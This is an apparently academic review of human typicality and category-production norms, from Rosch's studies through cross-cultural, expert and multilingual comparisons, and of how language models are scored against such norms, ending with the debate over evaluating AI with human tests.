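Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, report a ceiling alongside their results. They used an existing experiment in which about 30 people per category looked at five pictures from a category, such as dogs, and chose the most and the least typical. There are 20 possible answers, so a random guess is right 5% of the time. They combined five image models with three theories of how categories work, including prototypes and exemplars, and the best of the 15 combinations predicted 15.3% of the answers.

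The best model's score looks less poor when compared with how well people predict one another. Inbar and Golan left out each person in turn, predicted their answer from everyone else's, and were right 32.75% of the time. The best model got a little over a third of the way from guessing to this ceiling. The ceiling is low because the target is one person's choice rather than a group's average.

Neither Shani and colleagues nor Misra and colleagues report a noise ceiling for the classic norms, but one can be calculated for Rosch's 1975 list from her published results. The correlation of 0.97 between halves implies a reliability of at least 0.98 for all 209 students, and so a ceiling of about 0.99 for a model of those students' ratings. The average correlation of 0.57 to 0.66 between her ratings and the later British ones is a better guide to how well a good model of another group would score.

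The stability of the Princeton ratings is harder to estimate. McCloskey and Glucksberg printed each item's average typicality without its spread, so their tables don't show how closely the 24 raters agreed. If pairs of raters correlated at between 0.30 and 0.60, as in Barsalou's groups, the ceiling is between 0.95 and 0.99. The membership votes do allow a calculation, because the shares of yes answers and changed answers determine how much the students varied. For example, 52% of the answers counted a parachute as a vehicle, with a standard error of about eight percentage points. The released dataset has neither the votes nor the number of raters, so nobody can calculate a ceiling from it alone.

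### Change over fifty years

Some ratings should have changed since the 1970s and others hardly at all. Robins are the same, but vehicles, toys and diseases have changed, and so have some of the words. Some words on Uyeda and Mandler's furniture list were already going out of use. Their students gave "sofa" an average of 1.48 but "davenport", an older name for much the same thing, 3.26, with a standard deviation of 2.16. Students today would probably rate "davenport" an even worse example, because they don't know the word rather than because their idea of furniture has changed.

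Two groups of students have re-rated some of Rosch's categories. The table gives the correlations between their averages and hers.

| Category | Uyeda and Mandler (1980) | Scott (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Clothing | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Furniture | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Toys | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Vegetables | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sports | 0.86 | 0.89 |

After nearly thirty years, Scott's ratings agreed with Rosch's about as well as Uyeda and Mandler's had after five, except for toys. Noise in Scott's averages cannot explain the result for toys, since the two halves of the group that rated them agreed at 0.94. Scott's 20 items per category were a random sample of Rosch's words, including the odd ones, and odd items raise a correlation. Uyeda and Mandler used only the most common words, so the comparison somewhat understates the change. Scott did not test vehicles, where one would expect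 more change.

Production norms show a similar pattern. In 2004 James Van Overschelde and colleagues repeated the norms that Battig and Montague had collected in the 1960s, and found that 54 of the 56 categories were largely stable. The changes were mostly in categories that follow fashion, such as dances and first names. Among diseases, people named tuberculosis less often, and AIDS had appeared. Diseases are one of the Princeton categories, so a model that has learned from recent text which diseases people now think of first may lose points there because its knowledge is more current than the ratings.

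Repeating the ratings on the old words misses some changes, because new members of a category are not on the list. Uyeda and Mandler's list of 30 toys includes jacks, marbles and a top, but no video game.

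## How ratings differ by language, culture and expertise

Rosch's students differ from other people in more than when they gave their ratings. They were all native English speakers taking psychology classes in the United States, and the Princeton norms come from undergraduates at a single university. More raters of the same kind would make the averages more precise but no more representative.

### From the Dani to the categories of one culture

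Rosch's early work was with the Dani, who live in the highlands of western New Guinea and have only two basic colour words, roughly one for dark, cool colours and one for light, warm ones. She showed them a coloured chip, took it away, and half a minute later asked them to find the same colour among many others. They did better with the colours that speakers of other languages choose as the best examples of red, yellow or green, although they had no words for these.

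For her 1973 article *Natural Categories*, Rosch taught Dani volunteers new categories of colours and shapes. They learned a category faster when a good red, or a regular shape such as a circle or square, was at its centre. She inferred that some best examples come from human perception rather than from language.

Debi Roberson, Ian Davies and Jules Davidoff disputed Rosch's claim that the best examples of colours are universal in 2000, after running similar tests with the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea, whose language has five basic colour words. The Berinmo recognized the supposedly universal colours more often, but only because they chose those chips more often overall, including when they were wrong. They were better at telling colours apart across a boundary between two of their own colour words, but not across the English boundary between blue and green.

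The dispute over universal best examples concerns colour, where the case for them is strongest. Rosch did not claim that the order of her fruit or furniture lists was universal. In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), she limited her account to the categories that a culture has, and has words for, at a given time, and complained that people often misunderstood this. She also denied that her account was a model of how adults mentally process categories.

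In Rosch's account, categories follow bundles of attributes that occur together in the world as people perceive it, such as wings and feathers. But which attributes people notice depends on what they need to do and on the categories their culture already has, so people who deal with the same things in different ways may group them differently.

Rosch and her colleagues asked Americans to list attributes for words at three levels, such as tree, oak and white oak, to find the most general level at which things still have many attributes in common. Anthropologists' work on folk classification had led them to expect the level of oak and maple, but for these participants it was tree. Rosch's explanation was that the participants knew too little about the differences between kinds of tree.

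### Trees and birds for people who know them

Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, gave Rosch and Mervis's instructions to people who did know trees. Their 24 experts worked around Chicago as landscapers, park maintenance workers or taxonomists, who classify plants. The experts and 20 undergraduates rated 48 local species on how good an example of a tree each one was. For ten of the species, the table gives the average rank in each group.

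| Species | Experts' rank | Students' rank | Typical height (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White oak | 1 | 5 | 65 |
| Sugar maple | 2 | 7 | 68 |
| Northern red oak | 4 | 2 | 45 |
| Green ash | 10 | 36 | 55 |
| Tulip tree | 18 | 48 | 43 |
| Scotch pine | 30 | 9 | 45 |
| Tree of heaven | 41 | 43 | 50 |
| Box elder | 45 | 35 | 40 |
| Amur maple | 46 | 1 | 17 |
| Grey dogwood | 48 | 34 | 13 |

Over all 48 species, the two rankings correlate at only 0.38. The largest disagreement is over the Amur maple, a small tree that few of the students had heard of. The students still rated it the best example of all, probably because they assumed it was much like the maples they knew. Without this species, the correlation rises only to 0.46.

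Familiarity almost entirely predicted the students' ratings, with a correlation of 0.88 after allowing for the other factors. Lynch and colleagues doubt that the students thought unfamiliar trees were less tree-like. People may simply give low ratings to names they don't know. The weeping willow, the most familiar tree, ranked only 13th, perhaps because it looks unusual.

The experts rated tall trees as better examples and "weed trees" as worse ones. Weed trees are species, such as the tree of heaven, that have weak wood, make a mess or grow where nobody wants them. A tree's similarity to other trees had less influence, although Rosch and Mervis held that it should matter most. With the other factors controlled for, the ratings correlated at −0.59 with weediness, 0.54 with height and 0.35 with similarity. Lynch and colleagues describe these correlations as percentages of the variance, but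 they must be squared first, which gives about 35%, 29% and 12%.

The researchers decided to measure height only after noticing the pattern, so this result needs confirmation. As usual with Rosch's scale, the ratings are also ambiguous, since an expert might give the grey dogwood a 7 because it is a shrub rather than a poor example of a tree. However, height predicted the ratings across the whole range, not only near the boundary with shrubs.

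The three kinds of expert also differed somewhat. Weediness affected the ratings of all three, but height had a clear effect only on those of the landscapers and taxonomists. Even so, the groups' average ratings correlated with one another at 0.75 to 0.81, about twice as high as the experts' correlation with the students.

Differences between cultures can be just as large. Lynch and colleagues describe a 1999 study in which the anthropologist Scott Atran showed 104 pictures of Central American birds to students in Michigan and to Itza' Maya from the forest region of Petén in Guatemala. Both groups sorted the birds by similarity in ways that put small perching birds like sparrows close to the centre of the category. The students also chose these as the "true" birds, but the Itza' chose the wild turkey and its relatives, explaining that the wild turkey has tasty meat and is extremely beautiful.

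"True bird" may not mean quite the same as "good example of a bird", and the difference may be greater in one language than in the other. But the result still matters for the usual test of typicality in embeddings, which assumes that typical items lie closest to the category name. A model that reproduced the Itza' sorting perfectly would place the turkey far from the centre, so the test would miss the bird that the Itza' considered the best example.

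These comparisons do not separate the effect of culture from that of knowledge, because the Itza' differ from American students in both. In 2002 Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues added a third group, American bird experts, and used birds from both North and Central America. All three groups sorted the birds broadly alike, but the American experts sorted them more like the Itza' than like American undergraduates. Some of the apparent cultural difference may therefore come from the students' limited knowledge of birds.

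The groups differed more when they reasoned about birds. Only the undergraduates mostly treated a fact about a typical bird as better evidence about all birds than a fact about an untypical one. The Itza' often relied on ecology instead, such as where birds live and what they eat. Misra and colleagues' test of whether models treat "Robins can dax" as a good reason to believe that all birds can dax therefore looks for a pattern of reasoning that is typical of students but not universal.

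In *The Native Mind*, Medin and Atran review this research and conclude that findings from "standard populations" in industrialized societies often do not hold for humanity at large. They list typicality effects based on similarity among the findings that are absent or different elsewhere.

People in very different places seem to divide plants and animals in similar ways, and to disagree more about which members are the best examples. Atran, Estin and colleagues compared the levels at which Americans and Maya classify living things, and found that both groups favour the level the researchers call generic species, roughly the level of oaks and robins. The Americans leaned slightly towards more general groups and the Maya towards more specific ones, but the researchers considered this difference secondary.

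### The same language in two countries, and two languages in one person

In 1986 Paula Schwanenflugel and Mario Rey compared typicality ratings from people who spoke only Spanish or only English, and linked the differences to how familiar each group was with the items. In 1990 Pei-Jung Lin, Schwanenflugel and Joseph Wisenbaker compared Chinese and American children to see how cultural familiarity affects what they learn about categories.

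Culture can also make a difference within one language. Banks and Connell (2022), in *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories*, describe a comparison of production norms for 12 categories, collected at about the same time in Scotland and the United States. In half of the categories, including colours, musical instruments and four-footed animals, the two countries' production frequencies correlated at between 0.61 and 0.88. For occupations, clothing, sports and birds, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.29. In a second comparison, people in London and the United States named the same four fruits most often (apple, orange, pear and banana), but the top sports were soccer, rugby and tennis in London and American football, baseball and basketball in the United States.

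Researchers can study the effect of language without changing the culture by testing bilinguals. Ward, Chu and colleagues (2005), in *Divergence and Overlap in Bilingual Concept Representations*, had 36 Chinese–English bilinguals in Alabama list members of ten categories twice, a week apart. Half used the same language both times and half switched. The same-language group served as a baseline because people's lists vary from one session to the next even in one language, as Bellezza had found with English speakers.

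The overlap between lists, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical), averaged 0.60 for people who used one language and 0.45 for those who switched. Every category showed a drop, though for animals, entertainment and music it was small enough to be due to chance. Changing language therefore mattered, but less than the ordinary variation from one week to the next. Some of the drop could also come from vocabulary, if people could name a vegetable in Chinese but not in English.

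Ward and colleagues also reanalysed lists that bilingual students in Taiwan had made in the early 1970s, some in Chinese and some in English. For sports, the frequencies in the English lists correlated at 0.79 with those from American students some 30 years later, but at 0.52 with those in the Chinese lists. This is only one category, but it suggests that the language of the question affects which examples come to mind.

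Category boundaries also differ between languages. *Bilingualism and the semantic-conceptual interface* (2016) gives the example of the Spanish word "dedo", which covers both fingers and toes. Ward and colleagues describe a 2003 study in which Barbara Malt and Steven Sloman asked learners of English to name household containers and rate how typical they were of categories such as bottles and dishes. The longer the learners had lived among native speakers, the closer their answers came to those of native speakers, but they never matched exactly. A list of translated words misses such differences because it pairs each English word with a single word in the other language.

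### Five languages and one model

Gupta, Haarer and colleagues, in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* (2025), compared production norms in five languages for eight categories: animals, clothes, fruits, musical instruments, professions, sports, vegetables and vehicles. They ranked the items in each category by how many people had named them, then calculated the Spearman correlation between each pair of languages. Averaged over the eight categories, the correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.71. The correlation was highest between English and French, and Spanish correlated more strongly with English (0.63) than with Portuguese (0.48).

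Agreement varied more by category than by language. The median correlation between languages was about 0.8 for sports and vehicles and 0.7 for animals, but only 0.15 for vegetables and −0.11 for professions. Some of the agreement about sports may not be real, since "football" is popular everywhere but means different games in Europe and the United States.

These correlations are based on very few items, because Gupta and colleagues could use only those that appeared in all five sets of norms. That left 15 animals, 12 fruits, and six items each for clothes and vehicles. With six items, a rank correlation must reach 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Averaging over the categories helps, but even if two languages' ratings were unrelated, their average correlation could easily be 0.1 or 0.2 above or below zero. There are therefore too few items to tell whether Spanish is really closer to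 English than to Portuguese.

Requiring an item to appear in all five sets removes foods and jobs that people name in only one country, which makes the languages look more alike. But it also leaves mostly common items, whose order is hard to reproduce, and this lowers the correlations.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to rate the items for typicality from 1 to 10, and averaged ten answers for each item. The prompt was in the language of the norms and told the model to answer as a 35-year-old living in the country the norms came from. The table shows how well the model's rankings matched the human ones, using all the items in each set of norms. It also gives an outside estimate of each language's share of the training text for GPT-4o, the larger model in the same family.

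| Norms | Participants | Time per category | Correlation with GPT-4o-mini | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French (France) | 200 university students | 30 seconds | 0.74 | 2.9% |
| English (United States) | 246 adults of all ages | 30 seconds | 0.69 | 28% |
| German (Germany) | 20 people | no limit | 0.46 | 1.8% |
| Spanish (Spain) | 284 psychology students | 60 seconds | 0.44 | 2.8% |
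| Portuguese (Portugal) | over 300 children aged 3 to 12 | 30 to 90 seconds | 0.17 | 2.3% |

The amount of training text does not explain the differences well. French and Spanish had nearly the same share of it, but the model matched the French norms much better. Judging by the table, the human data matter too. The German norms come from only 20 participants, so they contain many ties and a lot of noise. The Portuguese norms come from children, so the low score of 0.17 reflects a comparison between the model's answers as an imaginary 35-year-old and those of schoolchildren and preschoolers.

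But the children cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also compared the model's own ratings across languages, with no human answers involved, and the Portuguese ratings again tended to agree least with the rest. Something about the model's Portuguese or the translated prompts must also have contributed.

The French and English scores are high for a comparison between two different measures. The model rated typicality, whereas the norms count how often people named each item. Uyeda and Mandler found an average correlation of only 0.55 between these measures, although the longer lists in the newer norms probably make agreement easier.

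Gupta and colleagues also found that when people's ratings in two languages agreed more closely, the model's ratings in those languages tended to as well. The correlation was 0.65, which they report as statistically significant (p = 0.042). But there are only ten pairs of languages, and they are not independent, because each language appears in four. Portuguese alone could produce much of the pattern, since its norms were unusual and the model's Portuguese ratings were poor.

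### American ratings for translated words

Shani and colleagues collected no new human data for the machine-translated Spanish, German, Italian and Russian versions of their dataset. Each translated word kept the category and typicality rating that American students had given the English original.

The translated lists can be used in the clustering test to check whether a model groups Russian or Italian words sensibly, because category membership mostly stays the same in translation. A sparrow is a bird in any language. Shani and colleagues found that larger models matched the categories better in all four other languages but not in English. As with the compression results, they attribute this to how little non-English text small models see in training. Comparing the models is fairly safe because every model got the same translations, including the mistakes.

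Comparisons between languages are less reliable. A lower score in Russian than in English could come from the model, from a bad translation, or from a category name that covers slightly different things in Russian. Isolated words are hard to translate correctly. If the program's input didn't show that "saw" was on a list of tools, it might have translated the word as a verb.

The typicality test is the least informative, because it shows only whether a model's Spanish embeddings reproduce the ratings of American students. The models did poorly in every language, and the researchers conclude that they preserve the internal structure of human concepts poorly across languages. But a model that matched Spaniards' ratings exactly would still lose points wherever Spaniards and Americans disagree. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, Spanish and American production norms correlated at 0.63. If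 typicality ratings agree about as well, a perfect model of Spanish speakers would score about 0.63 on the translated test.

Some translations refer to a different thing from the one the students rated. The usual German word for "robin" is "Rotkehlchen", which means the European robin, a much smaller species than the American robin. "Football" in Spanish is "fútbol", which means soccer, so to match the norms, a model tested in Spanish would have to give soccer the rating that the students gave American football.

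Banks and Connell count production norms in at least nine languages, and some published sets also include typicality ratings. Izura, Hernández-Muñoz and Ellis, for instance, collected ratings from adult speakers for 500 Spanish words, 100 in each of five categories. Two of these categories, furniture and clothing, are also on Rosch's list, so a researcher could score a model's Spanish embeddings against both the Spanish and the translated American ratings to see how much the choice of ratings matters.

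Shani and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their results hold for languages with different structures. The more serious gap is in the human data, since every rating in all five versions of the dataset comes from American students.

### Whether models know that societies differ

A model trained mostly on American sources may still predict accurately how people elsewhere see things. The best evidence on this comes from a different subject, social norms for behaviour. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated the appropriateness of 15 behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, in each of ten situations. They had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predict the average rating in each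 society.

The models underestimated the differences between societies. The spread of their estimates across societies was 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. They also often misjudged which societies were stricter. For a given behaviour and situation, their estimates correlated with the survey averages across societies at only 0.23 to 0.33 on average. They did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more openly about how cultures differ on these subjects.

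When the models rated different situations within one society, their answers varied more than people's did, so the understatement is not a general tendency to give cautious numbers. Asking in the local language raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 in a test with 16 societies, but it did not close the gap.

The researchers also asked for ratings without naming a society. In three of the four models, these ratings were closest to those the same model had given for the United States, and in the fourth the United States ranked second. But these ratings were not especially close to the answers Americans gave in the survey.

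These figures may not hold for typicality, because judging whether laughing at a funeral is acceptable differs from judging whether a turkey is a good example of a bird. Gupta and colleagues did find something similar, in that GPT-4o-mini's ratings mostly agreed better between languages than people's did. But their human data came from very different samples, which would lower the agreement between people even if their concepts were the same. Researchers could test this properly by collecting ratings of the same words, under the same instructions, from similar people in several countries, as the survey allowed Eriksson and colleagues to do.

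### Whether an American benchmark is good enough

One could reply that a benchmark need not represent everyone. Rosch's norms describe how American students in the 1970s rated English words, and testing how well a model predicts those ratings is reasonable. English makes up the largest share of many models' training text, and most users of a benchmark want a fixed target for comparing models.

This reply holds for comparisons between models, provided that the conclusions are limited to American English. An accurate label would also have to mention more than the language, with something like "typicality for American psychology students, 1970s". The Scottish and London norms show that English speakers in different countries can have different best examples, and the Chicago study shows that people in one city can disagree just as much if some of them work with trees.

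Shani and colleagues named their file *human-concepts* instead, and interpret the weak correlations as a difference between models and humans. The label alone doesn't justify that interpretation, because other groups of people would also differ from the students. British adults agreed with the students only moderately. The Chicago experts, scored against the undergraduates' ratings of trees, would get 0.38, about the same as BERT's 0.40 on Rosch's list when Misra's method supplies the probabilities. That score would not mean that landscapers lack a human concept of a tree.

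## Which concepts the lists cover and which they omit

Rating the same words in more countries would not fill the gaps in the lists. Rosch included only categories whose members can be shown in a picture, so nearly all her words name things one could photograph. The Princeton list is a little broader. The table gives examples from both lists and some kinds of concept they omit.

| Kind of concept | Categories on the lists |
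|---|---|
| Man-made things | furniture, vehicles, clothing, tools, toys, weapons, kitchen utensils |
| Living things and food | birds, fish, insects, animals, fruit, vegetables |
| Activities | sports |
| Natural events and illnesses | weather phenomena, diseases |
| Fields of study | sciences |
| Emotions | none |
| Roles, such as gift or predator | none, though toys and weapons come close |
| Categories that serve a goal, such as things to pack in a suitcase | none |
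| Kinds of one familiar object, such as chairs | very few |

### Abstract concepts

Banks and Connell class only 15 of the 56 categories in Battig and Montague's production norms as abstract, among them sciences and parts of speech. Many later researchers repeated those norms in full or in part. The team that extended them in English added one new abstract category, and the team that extended them in French added three.

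The classic lists therefore cannot show whether a model ranks anger and boredom as examples of an emotion the way people do. This gap could put text-only models at a disadvantage, because people learn about chairs partly by seeing and using them but learn about sciences or promises largely through language.

### Goals and roles

People also make up categories to serve a purpose. Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, gave the example of things to take from one's home during a fire, such as children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. The members share few attributes, and the dog is much more like other mammals than like the stereo.

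Barsalou compared nine ad hoc categories with nine of Rosch's ten common ones. Twenty students wrote down the first four members of each category they thought of. Together they named an average of 20 different members per common category and 37 per ad hoc category, which suggests that the ad hoc categories were less established in memory. Twelve other students rated the typicality of six members per category. Two students' ratings correlated at about 0.50 for common categories and 0.56 for ad hoc ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People can therefore agree about typicality in categories they have hardly ever thought about, so their agreement does not show that they have stored the concept.

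In 1985 Barsalou found that the best examples of goal-based categories are those closest to an ideal, not to the average member. The ideal thing to save from a fire might be irreplaceable and easy to carry, even if most things people save are neither. The Chicago tree experts' preference for tall trees fits the same pattern.

Ideals also matter for categories that depend on a role. Anything that hunts to satisfy a need is a predator, so lions and spiders both qualify although they look nothing alike. By one estimate, about half of the 100 most common nouns name roles or relations. In *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?* (2010), Rein, Goldwater and Markman tested 12 role categories, such as predator, gift and guest, and 12 kinds of man-made object, such as chairs and bicycles. They described an ideal member and an average member of each, using properties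 that other people had listed. Forty-six students used 11-point scales to rate how good an example each member was and to estimate how many other members of the category would share a new, unnamed property of that member.

| | Average member | Ideal member |
|---|---|---|
| Objects: how good an example | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| Roles: how good an example | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Objects: how widely the property is shared | 6.7 | 5.2 |
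| Roles: how widely the property is shared | 6.1 | 5.2 |

The average member was the better example for all 12 objects, but the ideal member was better for eight of the 12 roles. Students still generalised more from the average member for 11 of the 12 roles. The most typical birds are also close to the average bird, so typicality and closeness to the average predict the same result. Misra and colleagues' test of whether models generalise more readily from robins than from penguins may therefore measure the effect of closeness to the average rather than typicality.

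The usual model tests don't suit these categories. K-means puts each item in only one group, but the dog would have to be in two. Comparing an item with the average embedding of its category assumes that the best example is near the average.

### The basic level

People usually call a kitchen chair a chair, rather than furniture or a kitchen chair. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) calls this middle level the basic level. It is the most general level at which members of a category share many attributes, have similar shapes and are used with similar movements.

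In one of their experiments, 90 students named pictures of objects such as guitars, socks and trucks. Of the 1,618 names, 1,595 were at the basic level and only one was more general. Students used basic names even when a general word such as "furniture" would have been enough to tell the pictures apart. Others could match the pictures to the general names without error, so ignorance does not explain the preference. People were also fastest at confirming that a basic name fit a picture, taking 535 milliseconds on average for names such as "chair", compared with 591 for general names such as "furniture" and 659 for specific ones such as "kitchen chair".

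The classic lists include "chair" as an item under furniture, but nobody rated how good an example of a chair a rocking chair is. Birds are an exception because the lists treat "bird" as a category, although the word, like "tree", behaved as a basic-level word. The textbook category of birds is thus less general than furniture or vehicles, and results for birds may not carry over to those categories.

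Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested whether two open models that accept pictures use basic-level names. They asked the models to describe the main subject of each of 28,250 photographs in as few words as possible. Llama 3.2 Vision's answers contained the photograph's basic-level label 60% of the time, and Molmo's did 52% of the time. Sawyer and colleagues consider this consistent with human behaviour because both figures are above 50%, but the students in 1976 used basic names 99% of the time. The comparison is rough because a program searched the answers for the label and would presumably have counted a correct synonym as a miss.

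### What the ratings leave open

Typicality ratings cannot easily distinguish prototype theories from exemplar theories. Both kinds of model represent the members of a category as points in a space, with similar members close together. The similarity between two points is e^(−d), where d is the distance between them. In the standard prototype model, an item's typicality is its similarity to the average of all the members. In the exemplar model, it is the sum of its similarities to every member, including itself.

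Suppose a category contains three birds, and on an invented scale the duck scores 0, the robin 2 and the sparrow 3. Their average score is 1.67.

| Bird | Typicality in the prototype model | Typicality in the exemplar model |
|---|---|---|
| robin | 0.72 | 1.50 |
| sparrow | 0.26 | 1.42 |
| duck | 0.19 | 1.19 |

Both models rank the birds in the same order, so their Spearman correlations with human ratings are the same. To distinguish the models, researchers have to look for categories in which the predictions differ.

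Voorspoels, Vanpaemel and Storms had earlier fitted a prototype model and an exemplar model to ratings for 12 everyday categories. The exemplar model fit better, whether they used average ratings or those of individual people, but they had assumed that the prototype must be the exact average of the members. In *Modeling Typicality* (2008), they also tried a prototype that could lie anywhere in the space, and placed it where it best predicted the ratings.

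They used 11 categories of animals and man-made things, and spaces of two to ten dimensions. The exemplar model again did better than the average prototype in almost every case, but the movable prototype did better than both whenever the space had at least three dimensions. In the two-dimensional spaces, where its position was easiest to inspect, the movable prototype usually lay further from the neighbouring categories than the average prototype did, exaggerating what sets a category apart, as a caricature does.

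The later result is also inconclusive. All three models had the same number of adjustable values, up to ten for categories of 20 to 33 items. The researchers fitted these values to the same ratings they used to judge the models, so part of the movable prototype's advantage may come from greater flexibility. If psychologists cannot easily infer a representation from people's ratings, agreement with those ratings does not show which representation a language model uses either.

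The norms also come from adults who had learned the categories long ago. Rosch and colleagues studied earlier stages by showing young children three pictures and asking which two were the same kind of thing. Three-year-olds were right 99% of the time on pairs such as two cats, but only 55% of the time on pairs such as a car and a train. Guessing would give 33%. Four-year-olds were right 96% of the time on the harder pairs.

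A model that matches adult ratings may have learned the categories quite differently from a child. Shani and colleagues found that agreement with the human categories rose early in OLMo's training, but they tested mostly general categories. To compare the model's learning with a child's, they would also need to test whether it groups cats with cats before it groups cats with dogs.

### Newer norms

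Several newer collections fill some of these gaps. The Leuven norms, which Simon De Deyne and colleagues published in 2008, record the features of each item as well as its typicality. Four people judged which of 765 features applied to each of 129 animals, and four judged 1,295 features for 166 man-made things. Researchers can use the norms to check whether a model that agrees with people about typicality does so for similar reasons. However, the norms are in Dutch and cover mostly concrete things.

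Production norms by Nichol Castro and colleagues (2021) are more recent than the classic lists and come from American adults of all ages, not only students. Like other production norms, they do not measure typicality directly.

Banks and Connell address the shortage of abstract concepts most directly, with 50 abstract categories alongside 67 concrete ones. Sixty native English speakers at Lancaster University in Britain named as many members of each category as they could in a minute. Their answers included 2,445 category-member pairs that more than one person gave. A separate group rated the typicality of about 80% of these pairs. Banks and Connell also published the original answers and, where participants allowed it, the recordings, so other researchers can check how they grouped words such as "sofa" and "couch". The people naming members were 22 years old on average, so the norms broaden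 the range of concepts more than the range of people.

The THINGS database, which Martin Hebart and colleagues introduced in 2019, contains photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Hebart and colleagues later collected millions of judgments in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. These judgments compare objects from different categories, which the classic typicality ratings do not. Researchers could use them to build the human similarity map that would make the compression test fairer. But the database has no abstract concepts.

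### Whether to use human tests at all

Better lists would not answer the more basic objection to using human tests on AI at all. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died.

Their argument starts from how psychologists make a test. Psychologists define a trait, write questions meant to reflect it, and give them to a sample of the people they want to measure. They then check whether the answers vary together as the theory predicts. Language models are not part of that population, so they may not have the trait, and even if they do, their answers may not reflect it.

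Sühr and colleagues therefore ask for evidence of measurement invariance before anyone compares models with people. Two test-takers with the same level of a trait should be equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here F is the distribution of the answers X, ξ is the trait, y is a particular level of it, and g is the group.

Similar average scores are not enough to show that a model answers as people do. On a personality questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, the human averages in one sample lay between 2.89 and 3.66. Because some questions are reverse-scored, a model that gave the same answer every time would also score near the middle.

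Measurement invariance does not apply neatly to category norms, because Rosch's questionnaire measures how people see robins and penguins rather than a trait that some raters have more of than others. But the warning that agreement can be easy to get still applies, since word frequency alone matched the young British adults' ratings almost as well as BERT's probabilities did.

Wording is another risk. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reworded questions slightly in ways that greatly changed their meaning, and the models' answers then differed notably from people's. This happened even with CENTAUR, a model trained further on people's answers in psychological experiments. A model that matches people well under Rosch's instructions might therefore not match them when the question is reworded. Schröder and colleagues recommend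 checking models against human answers in every new application, which requires more human data.

The best reply to Sühr and colleagues is that some questions are about resemblance to people. No test designed only for AI could establish whether a model sorts birds or ranks fruit as people do. In *Machine Psychology* (2023), Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues also defend running psychology experiments on models to discover patterns of behaviour that ordinary benchmarks miss. Sühr and colleagues accept benchmarks for ranking models, but note that the rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data.

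The reply is convincing as long as researchers claim only resemblance on the task they tested. For broader claims, Sühr and colleagues want a network of predictions, each of which could fail. Typicality already has such a network in people, since it predicts how fast they verify sentences and which items they name first. Researchers could test whether a model also names first, and generalises most readily from, the items it rates as typical. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) recommends combining behavioural experiments like these with interpretability methods, which trace a model's answers to processes inside it.
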